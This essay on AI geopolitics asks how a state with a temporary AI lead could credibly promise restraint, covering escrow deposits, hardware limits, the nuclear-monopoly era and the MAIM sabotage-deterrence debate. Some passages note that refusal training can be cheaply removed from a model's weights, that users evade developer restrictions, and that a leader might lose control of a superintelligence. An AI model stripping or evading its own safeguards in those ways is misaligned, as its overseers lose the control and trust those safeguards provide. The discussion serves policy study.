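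Developers already publish model specifications, documents that describe how they want an AI system to behave. Patell and Guest propose adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these documents. The United States promised such respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The system would then refuse to help destroy another state's independence, even if its own government asked. Delaney likewise hopes for AI that would be unwilling to help its host country disempower others.

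Current training methods cannot guarantee such behaviour. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The follower would have to know that the leader had not secretly done this and had no hidden AI system without the rule. Proving that no such system exists is much harder than proving that one does, and might require the leader to account for most of its computing power.

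Even a system that obeyed the rule could help a government attack its rival. It might design a sensor for tracking whales that turned out to be good at finding submarines. To prevent this, a developer would have to stop its AI from helping with much useful science.

An AI that respects sovereignty might still help build a successor that does not. The rule would have to pass from each generation of AI to the next, which is harder than making one system follow it. A temporary lead makes this easier because the guarantee has to survive fewer generations. If the leader trains a major new model every six months, a nine-month guarantee has to survive only one or two. During an intelligence recursion, though, there might be many more generations in nine months.

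A short guarantee would also be less dangerous than a permanent one. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making AI behaviour permanent could preserve mistakes or serve someone with bad intentions, and that people may need to change an AI's goals to correct it.

The leader could build limits into chips or weapons instead. Chips that enforce rules on what AI can do may take several years to develop, so they could arrive after the leader's window of advantage has opened. "Active shields", an idea of the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up so much of the leader's arsenal that the leader could not win with its other weapons. The follower would also need to check that the restriction works and look for hidden weapons without it.

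Both sides would also have reasons to fool an active shield. Its owner might fake an attack on itself to release the weapons, while an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler rule, such as having a missile disable itself in another country's airspace, would be easier to enforce because it depends only on the missile's location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised launches, but these stop individual officers rather than the government that owns the weapons.

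Patell and Guest also suggest more modest steps, such as appointing officials with a record of respecting sovereignty and giving Congress more information about secret weapons programmes that use AI. None would be convincing alone, though several together might be. But new rules for AI weapons, though meant to reassure the follower, could frighten it if it takes them as a sign that such weapons are close.

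### Deposits and automatic penalties

Under an escrow arrangement, a leader would deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it attacked. Unlike damage to its reputation, this penalty would not depend on angry voters or on other governments still being strong enough to punish it. In the game, a deposit works if it is worth at least *V* to an aggressive leader.

Deciding when the third party should return the assets is difficult. If it returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait for that date, take them back and attack the next day. If it returned them as soon as the leader reached a certain level of AI, the penalty would disappear just as the leader became dangerous.

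Patell and Guest offer two ways around this problem. One is a deposit that the leader can keep using, so it never has to be returned. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country that it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would have to be independent enough to defy the United States but trustworthy enough not to hand the chips to China, and there may not be many such countries.

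The other option is to return the deposit well after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI. Suppose the period is 18 months and the follower expects to need nine to catch up. The follower would have a margin of nine months for delays, and could use the time to negotiate or improve its own AI. If the leader reached the agreed level two years later than expected, the protection would start two years later. With a fixed calendar date, those two years would have counted toward the period even though the danger had not yet begun.

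This arrangement also gives the leader a reason to be open. If it hid a breakthrough, the 18 months would not start and it would wait longer for its assets. It would be more tempted to claim a breakthrough too early than to hide one, so that the period ended while its advantage was still growing. Inspectors could guard against this by requiring a demonstration, since it is easier for a leader to prove that a system has a certain ability than to prove that it has no such system. Choosing which ability to test will be harder. Mazarr and Delaney both expect no single threshold at which AI becomes decisive, so the agreement would probably need several tests, including tests of some skills that would help to find or disable nuclear weapons.

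The size of the deposit is another problem. Very powerful AI might make a state so rich that losing even a sum that seems enormous today would hardly matter to it, and a larger deposit might be politically impossible now. Patell and Guest suggest depositing assets that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, or a deposit that grows with the economy. But the threat of losing an artefact, even the original Declaration of Independence, seems very unlikely to stop a government seeking world domination. Chips seem more promising, because losing them would directly weaken the leader's AI.

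A dominant leader might take its assets back by force. The third party could threaten to destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, so the leader would have to strike the follower and the escrow at the same time. That is harder than striking the follower alone, but perhaps not much harder for a state that can already find and destroy a nuclear arsenal.

With an automatic penalty, no third party would have to decide whether to punish the leading state. If sensors detected a first strike by that state, the penalty might cut power to its military data centres or lock some of its weapons. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which any participant could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council. UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

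A leader whose advantage is temporary might not have to destroy anything permanently to reassure a rival. If it launched a strike, a lock that disabled enough of its computing power for a year could let a follower nine months behind catch up. This penalty would not become trivial as the leader grew richer, because it takes away part of the leader's advantage. But it would come too late if the strike had permanently disarmed the follower.

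A follower could also feed the sensors fake evidence of an attack to shut down the leader's AI, so the leader would want a way to cancel a false alarm. But the leader might also use it to cancel a real one. Patell and Guest describe escrow, active shields and automatic penalties as speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

### Ending by date or by condition

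Two states can agree on a date for the promise to end without agreeing on anything else. Everyone knows when it arrives, and neither side can move it by hiding information. But both have to choose it before they know how long the lead will last. The promise ends too soon if the follower catches up later than expected. If the follower catches up early, the old leader may still be bound after being overtaken, and may break the promise out of fear.

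A promise that lasted until the follower was no longer vulnerable would fit the follower's need much better. There would be no reason to strike when it lapsed, because the leader would have no advantage left to use. But someone would have to decide when the follower had become safe. The leader would have reason to exaggerate the follower's progress, and the follower would have reason to hide it, perhaps by withholding its best models from public tests. A follower that had become safe by improving its nuclear forces would be even less willing to prove it, since the proof might show the leader how to find those forces.

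AI companies and their critics are already debating both kinds of ending, though mainly to make AI safer rather than to reassure a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI. As a first step, Anthropic has adopted a voluntary rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Like the escrow period, these waits begin with an event and end after a fixed time.

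Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that a recursion would run through six more generations of Anthropic's models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. If American companies waited and Chinese ones did not, the longer waits could in principle use up a nine-month lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. But a pause long enough to reassure Beijing might eliminate the lead that Amodei wants democracies to keep.

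In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. A pause with this condition suits that aim better than one with a fixed end date. But the United States would judge whether China was determined to race, and a new administration could reach that judgement in its first week.

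A promise could combine a minimum term with a condition. It might start when the leader passed an agreed set of tests, last at least 18 months, and then continue for as long as independent testers found a dangerous gap between the two sides. Like some arms treaties, it could also have a final date, several years away, by which the two governments had to renegotiate it. The final date would bring back some of the risk of an attack on the day the promise lapsed, but much less than a date close to the expected end of the lead would.

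The leader could recover its deposit in stages. Suppose that domination is worth 100 at the start and that this value falls steadily to zero over the nine months the follower needs to catch up. After three months an aggressive leader could gain only 67, so it could safely be given back a third of a deposit of 100. If the follower took 18 months instead, the same schedule would return the deposit too quickly. After six months only 33 would remain, while domination would still be worth 67. Returning each part only after testers confirmed that the gap had narrowed would prevent this.

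A promise of restraint works better if it lasts for a fixed minimum period and then ends only when tests show that the gap between the leader's and the follower's AI systems is harmless. That holds only if the testers can see the leader's best systems. If they can test only what companies have released, they could miss a secret breakthrough and judge the gap harmless, and the promise would end just when the follower needed it most. In that case, a long fixed term would be safer than a condition nobody could check.

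## Does a lead that is about to end tempt its holder to use it?

Rendall and colleagues note that people since Thucydides have blamed wars on the fear of being overtaken. A state that leads in AI but expects a rival to catch up has the same fear, and for a while may have the means to act on it. In Powell's model, a leader at its peak has the most to gain from attacking. But a state that will soon lose its advantage may also want rules that protect whoever is weaker, and it can bargain for better ones while it is still strong.

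### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios for preventive war over AGI. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. RAND, an American research organisation, published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

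In a framework that Clark (2025) quotes in issue 430 of the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, the pressure to attack depends on four variables: the shift in power that a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict here includes a stronger rival making excessive demands without going to war.

Judged by these variables, a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than one trying to prevent a monopoly. A state that attacks before anyone has AGI is relying on a forecast, since the rival's project might fail or matter less than expected. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do, and could use it to make an attack cheaper and more effective. Karl Mueller, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also thinks preventive attack could appeal to a state that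 had developed AGI and was determined to keep its advantage.

Burdette and Demelash think the risk is high if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and highest if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets there first. The risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that are behind will feel they have time to catch up.

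A belief that first-mover advantages last will frighten a follower, but its effect on the leader depends on why the advantage would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) considers whether an early lead in AGI could reinforce itself until it became economic dominance. A leader that expected this would have little need to attack anyone. The danger is a leader that believes its advantage will soon end if it does nothing but will last if it uses force. It would also have to believe it could attack without setting off a general war that might ruin it anyway.

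None of these beliefs has to be true to tempt a leader to act. Mueller thinks that what decision-makers expect of AGI matters more for stability than how fast it is approaching. Perry World House argues that first-mover advantages in war will be smaller than many people assume, and that policymakers who accept this will have less incentive to race in secret. Clark points out that advisers who explain to governments how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely. Keeping quiet doesn't seem much safer, since leaders might then discover AI's importance suddenly, in the middle of a crisis.

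A proposal to attack a rival while still ahead has already appeared in the press. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, September 2026) attributes the idea to a former Obama administration official. One former official's view is weak evidence of what a government would do. There is much better evidence from the last time the United States expected to lose a technological monopoly.

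### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. Its officials knew this would not last, but disagreed about when it would end. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, warned that a country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20. By 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and by mid-1950 at the earliest.

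The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not heard about the test repeated their estimate that the Soviets would have a bomb in 1953. Bush and Conant had been about right, but the official forecast was off by nearly four years.

In the summer of 1949, American officials mistakenly thought their nuclear monopoly would last several more years. This mistake probably made a last-minute attack less likely, because few of them would have felt they had to attack soon or lose the chance. An AI leader could be just as wrong about its rival's secret work, although it can test the models that the rival releases.

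Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the Soviets should be told to leave Berlin and eastern Germany or have their cities razed.

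Public calls for preventive war grew louder after the Soviet atomic test. In August 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. Soon afterwards Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson.

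### Why the United States held back

For most of its atomic monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to win a war with them. In 1947 it had 13, none of them assembled, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In early 1948 it had only about 30 bombers that could carry them.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Soviet nuclear weapons (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
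| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |

More bombs would not have solved the problem of the Soviet army. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would badly damage Soviet industry but not defeat the country. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States would then have had to fight its way back onto the continent, as it had in 1944, and its allies would have suffered most of the damage. The United States also needed some of those allies' airfields to reach Soviet targets.

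American officials also had moral objections. In a September 1950 broadcast, President Harry Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators". NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of that year, rejected preventive war partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It also described it as doubtful that an atomic attack would make the Soviet government surrender. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that drafted the paper between February and April 1950, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

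It is hard to tell how much the moral objection mattered during the monopoly, because no plan looked likely to work anyway. The debate of the early 1950s is more informative, since by then the United States had a much larger arsenal.

### The advantage after the monopoly

In *A Wasting Asset* (winter 1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg traced American thinking from 1949 to 1954. He found that interest in preventive war was much more common inside the government than official denials suggested. He also found that fear of a shifting nuclear balance affected policy, even though no president chose such a war.

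In the winter of 1950–51, after China had entered the Korean War, American officials thought the Soviet Union was better prepared for a general war than the United States was, so they were cautious while they rearmed. By 1953 the United States had a large and growing nuclear force, and Washington was more willing to consider widening the war in Korea. Officials then began to worry that Soviet hydrogen bombs would soon end this advantage too.

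The United States was in a much stronger position three or four years after losing its nuclear monopoly than it had been for most of the monopoly. An AI leader's strongest period might also come after its lead has ended if its armed forces are slow to adopt new systems.

In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. The head of the army, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles. President Dwight Eisenhower, who had raised the possibility of preventive war the year before, told senior officers in June that victory would leave them with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of the year, official policy explicitly rejected preventive war.

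Eisenhower's objection applies even to a war the United States could have won. Destroying the Soviet state would not have produced a secure peace, because someone would have had to govern what was left. This makes American restraint in 1954 stronger evidence than American restraint in 1947, although by 1954 the Soviet Union could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, certainly against Europe.

Trachtenberg's account also suggests that a fading advantage can have effects short of war. A leader may make harsher demands or take more risks in a crisis while it is still ahead. An AI follower may be more likely to face this kind of pressure than a surprise attack, and a promise that covered only attacks would not prevent the pressure.

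### Why Stalin waited

Joseph Stalin tried to end the American nuclear monopoly as soon as possible. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a special committee under the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria to run a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had supplied details of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied that design for their first test.

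Until the Soviet bomb programme succeeded, Stalin relied on other kinds of strength. He kept enough troops in Eastern Europe to threaten America's allies, and built up Soviet air defences. He also tried not to look afraid, telling a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin while the United States still had its nuclear monopoly. But he did not order his forces to shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city, and he lifted the blockade after eleven months.

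Stalin's patience fits the idea that a follower will wait if it expects to catch up, but a simpler explanation is that he had no good way to attack the American programme. Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions, and an invasion of Western Europe would have brought on the atomic attack he wanted to avoid. The Soviet Union had also just lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. A state that trails in AI may have easier ways to interfere with its rival, including sabotage.

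Some of China's leaders may have a different reason for preferring to wait. Mueller suggests they might adopt a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies do the pioneering work and then exploiting it. Stalin's programme worked in much this way.

Early in 1950, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test, Stalin approved North Korea's plan to invade the South. Historians disagree about how much the bomb influenced his decision, because the Communist victory in China had also changed his prospects in Asia. Whoever holds a lead will worry that a rival may become bolder once it catches up, and this case offers little reassurance.

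### Other leaders that expected to lose an advantage

The American record shows that a state can expect to lose a great advantage, debate whether to use it before then, and still let it end. But one case can't show how often states do this, or what Truman would have done with an easy way to disarm the Soviet Union permanently, which he never had.

The United States faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, it considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had an envoy ask whether the Soviet Union would help stop the programme, but Moscow showed no interest. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. This second case of restraint is useful evidence because China was a far weaker target than the Soviet Union had been, but it is not fully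 independent of the first, since the same country had already debated such an attack.

Japan made the opposite choice in 1941. Its navy had about 70 per cent of the American navy's strength and expected that share to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the United States was building ships so quickly. An American oil embargo also limited how long Japan could wait. Japan was never ahead overall, but its leaders thought their position in the Pacific would only get worse. They attacked Pearl Harbor even though the United States had a much larger economy and they had no plan for conquering the country. A government may accept very poor odds if it expects its chances to disappear.

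### Binding oneself while still ahead

A state that expects to lose its advantage could also use it to set international rules. The political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what the winners of major wars did with their power after 1815, 1919 and 1945. Ikenberry argues that a leading state can gain by limiting its own freedom of action. It sets up institutions that give weaker states a say, and those states accept its leadership in return. Because institutions are hard to change, the leader may still benefit from them after its power declines.

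In this account the leader also locks something in, but the other states have agreed to it. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such agreements more easily, because foreign governments can see how a democracy makes decisions and can try to influence those decisions.

Ikenberry's main example is the American-led order of military alliances and economic institutions after 1945. America's partners were mostly allies or defeated countries under occupation, and many of them feared the Soviet Union. Schweller argued in a 2001 review that the rivalry with the Soviet Union explained American restraint better than the institutions did. If so, Ikenberry's best example provides little evidence about whether two rivals could make the same bargain with each other.

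The United States offered the Soviet Union a deal on nuclear weapons in June 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would have given up its weapons, but only after the inspections and controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and the negotiations failed.

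As Moscow saw it, the plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while letting the Americans keep their bombs for years and their knowledge permanently. A leader's offer to bind both sides can therefore look to the follower like an attempt to lock in the lead. A follower would have the same suspicion about a freeze on AI development at today's levels. Mazarr proposes mutual promises not to attack AI programmes, which would ask less of the follower because it could keep trying to catch up.

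### Compromise when power changes hands

The economists Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul studied a similar problem in domestic politics in *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000). In their model, two parties divide a fixed sum every period. Power passes between them unpredictably, and the party in power can take as much as it likes. No court enforces a fair division, but the party in power may still share because it expects to be out of office later.

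In the best arrangement the parties can sustain, they keep the existing division, even when power changes hands, until the party in power would do better by walking away. They then adjust it just enough to prevent that. Each party's share therefore depends on the recent history of power as well as on who holds office today.

A simplified example shows why expecting to lose power can make a party more generous. Suppose that taking everything is worth 100 to the party in power and leaves the other with nothing. Sharing is worth 60 to each of them, because each spends its half on what it cares about most. If either party ever takes everything, neither shares again. Let *q* be the chance that power changes hands each term, with δ again the weight put on the next term. The party in power then prefers to share if

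*q* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is 0.9, the party in power shares if its chance of losing power is at least 22 per cent a term. If it thought the chance was lower, it would take everything. The prospect of losing power therefore persuades a party to hold back, unlike in Powell's model, where the prospect of decline tempts a state to attack.

The results differ because a party in this model can take the current term's money but cannot prevent the next change of power, whereas the winner of a war in Powell's model can keep its opponent out for good.

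### When a leader would attack

This rough calculation combines the two arguments but comes from neither model. Suppose a leader will be ahead for three of the next 20 years and values all 20 years equally. If it shows restraint, it gets 60 a year during the lead. After the lead ends, it still gets 60 a year if the follower shows restraint in return, but only 20 if the follower exploits its new strength.

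An attack brings the leader 100 a year during the lead. Afterwards it gets 100 a year if it has locked in its gains, and 20 if it has failed and now faces a hostile equal. The attack also does lasting damage that costs the leader *C* a year. If *k* is the chance of locking in the gains and *r* is the chance that the follower would return the favour, then the leader does better by attacking if

6 + 68*k* − 34*r* > *C*.

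The table gives the chance of lock-in above which the leader would attack.

| Chance that the follower returns the favour | No damage to the leader | Damage of 20 a year | Damage of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always attacks | 21% | 79% |
| 50% | 16% | 46% | Never attacks |
| 100% | 41% | 71% | Never attacks |

A leader that expects no mercy later is much more willing to attack, even though its lead is no larger. An impatient leader is also more willing to attack. If damage is 20 a year and the follower is certain to repay restraint with restraint, a government that looks only five years ahead would attack if the chance of lock-in were above 38 per cent, instead of 71 per cent. A president facing an election, or a ruler who fears being overthrown, may value later protection even less.

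In these terms, the United States in the late 1940s had a poor chance of locking in a victory and would have suffered heavily for trying. Those reasons alone may explain its restraint. It also probably expected little goodwill from Stalin, so its restraint is weak evidence that hopes of reciprocity can hold back a country with a lead.

AI could change both of these, but Fearon doubts that it would change them enough. He guesses that even a leader who believed a nuclear first strike had become more promising would probably not launch one deliberately, because few political goals would be worth the risk. He thinks war is more likely to come from a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. He adds that if both sides can hack each other's military systems, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work. A state that could secure its own systems while disabling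 its rival's would have much more reason for confidence, at least for a while.

Reciprocity may be harder to arrange between AI powers than between political parties. Dixit, Grossman and Gul assume that power can keep changing hands and that the party out of office survives to hold it again. If the United States and China expected the lead in AI to pass back and forth for decades, each would have a reason to respect rules that protected the other. If both expected an intelligence recursion to settle the contest permanently, the leader could not count on its restraint being returned. It might still hold back because it feared retaliation or did not want to dominate anyone.

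The temptation need not be greatest just before the lead ends. As the follower catches up, it becomes harder to disarm or keep down, so the leader has less chance of locking in its advantage and would suffer more if it attacked. A leader is probably most dangerous near its peak, when its restraint is also worth the most to the follower. If it waits until the two sides are almost equal before proposing rules, the follower may prefer to wait a few more months and negotiate from a stronger position.

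## Does the threat of sabotage still deter when the lead is temporary?

A follower that doubts the leader's restraint could try to keep the leader from reaching its peak. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a deterrence strategy on this idea and named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Every state can foresee this, so the threat should deter them all from trying.

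The leader might also lose control of its superintelligence and endanger everyone, so a follower could have reason to sabotage the project even if it trusted the leader's intentions.

### Acting before the danger arrives

Under MAIM, states would start with espionage and covert interference. If the rival kept going, they would escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and at the extreme to wider hostilities. The mild early steps give the rival a chance to back down.

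Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already sabotage rivals' AI projects. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would divert a lot of time and effort from competing with rivals.

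As Delaney points out, supporters of MAIM make two separate claims. They predict that states will sabotage threatening AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They also recommend making this situation more stable by discussing what would provoke an attack, allowing some inspection, and not protecting data centres so heavily that rivals panic.

MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike. They find that MAIM lacks some of these and may lack the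 rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that several of the features matter only for retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. A government with a secure second strike can wait until it is sure an attack has happened, but a government that waits for certainty under MAIM may act too late.

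### What would trigger an attack?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports an international halt to the development of the most advanced AI, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing a red line. The deterring state must be able to explain that line and see when the rival crosses it, and it needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The rival must also expect to lose more than it would gain, and must take those losses into account.

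Hendrycks has suggested intelligence recursion as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. A company could also approach it in many small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Forbidding only the dangerous skills is difficult too, since a model better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training.

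Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They add that vague red lines often work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what would get one of its aircraft shot down near NATO countries, and that uncertainty makes it more careful.

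These examples are only partly reassuring. A government has little reason to attack a power grid in peacetime, whereas companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving their AI. A trigger set at "fully autonomous" research may also come too late, because research could already be ten times faster while people still did a tenth of the work.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

A red line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes four difficulties with detecting this. First, spies can count chips and data centres, but these may reveal little about new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Second, progress may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to keep up. Third, the agencies would have to watch many laboratories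 at once. Fourth, the same spying could also steal technology, which the target may find just as threatening.

A state could lose its independence if it misses a rival's breakthrough, or start a war if it mistakenly believes a rival has made one. Arnold imagines American officials wrongly concluding that chips meant for a national cloud computing service are part of a bid for superintelligence. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to make this kind of mistake.

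False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is running a recursion, and that an intelligence agency would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time but would also raise the alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. Only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be real. They would be very useful for deciding where to look next, but a poor basis for a bombing.

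Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state must be able to see a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish it, and only the inspections would let it do so. It could threaten other targets to force its rival to accept inspections, but that would be a much more aggressive policy. The circularity is easier to avoid if states begin with something they can already see, such as the construction of large data centres. MIRI itself favours earlier red lines around chip production or large concentrations of computing power.

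### Would a state carry out the threat?

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that the threat is not credible. They wrote that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure enough of its intelligence to justify a war. They feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

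The leader could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American government said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. A missile attack would be riskier still, because the United States might not be able to tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one before it landed.

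Another problem, which Rehman and colleagues raise, is that a state that stops its AI programme because of the threat loses the programme, which is roughly what would happen if it ignored the threat and was sabotaged. It therefore has little to lose by continuing.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and the project costs 10. If the leader would lose only the project to sabotage, it should go ahead unless the sabotage is at least 90 per cent likely to work. Sabotage that reliable is hard to achieve. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, China and the United States often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly.

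If the saboteur would inflict a further 100 in damage whenever it stopped the project, the required chance of success would fall to 45 per cent. But the saboteur would then be threatening much more than an AI programme, which would make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because it would push that state towards less risky research methods and make it spend heavily on protection. If the state ignored every warning, others would know that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more willing to act as they understand the stakes. The claim that MAIM would be useful against a racing state is more modest, and easier to believe, than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

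*Against racing to AGI* adds that MAIM works only if both sides already believe in it. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect anyone to attack a data centre over it.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney puts rough numbers on the prediction, taking the United States as the leader:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
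| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more.

The calculation probably understates the chance of a delay. The second step already includes a six-month delay, so the first two steps alone put the chance at 42 per cent. The third step is whether the United States then gives up the race, so the 25 per cent is better read as the chance that MAIM works as its supporters hope. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the United States slows down before China has attacked anything. But the inputs are one researcher's judgements, and lowering each by ten points would reduce the result from 25 to 15 per cent.

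Delaney's first step is the most sensitive to how long the lead will last. If Chinese leaders expect to have similar systems within months, they may not expect to lose their power.

### Would fear of an accident be enough?

Sabotage would matter less if the danger of racing were enough to make states hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model published in December 2025, suggests that they might race anyway, however bad the expected disaster is.

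Two identical states are competing to deploy human-level AI worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and the first state to deploy gets most of its value, while the other gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. The first state can expect

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever

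*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

But going first is worth more than nothing only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π].

If *V* falls between these two values, each state races even though it expects a net loss from winning. This range is the model's "suicide region".

For example, let *I* be 10, π be 0.8 and *D* be 500, and suppose the loser gets nothing. A state will race if the AI is worth more than 12.5, although deploying it brings a net gain on average only if it is worth more than 137.5. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the second figure to 262.5 and leaves the first unchanged.

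The result depends on the assumption that a state can't reduce the risk of disaster by holding back. If it doesn't deploy the AI, its rival will, with the same chance of an accident. A nuclear first strike is different. A state that holds back can expect the peace to continue, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason not to attack. The paper also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states can choose not to race. In that model, two states can cooperate if the expected harm from an accident is greater than the advantage of going first.

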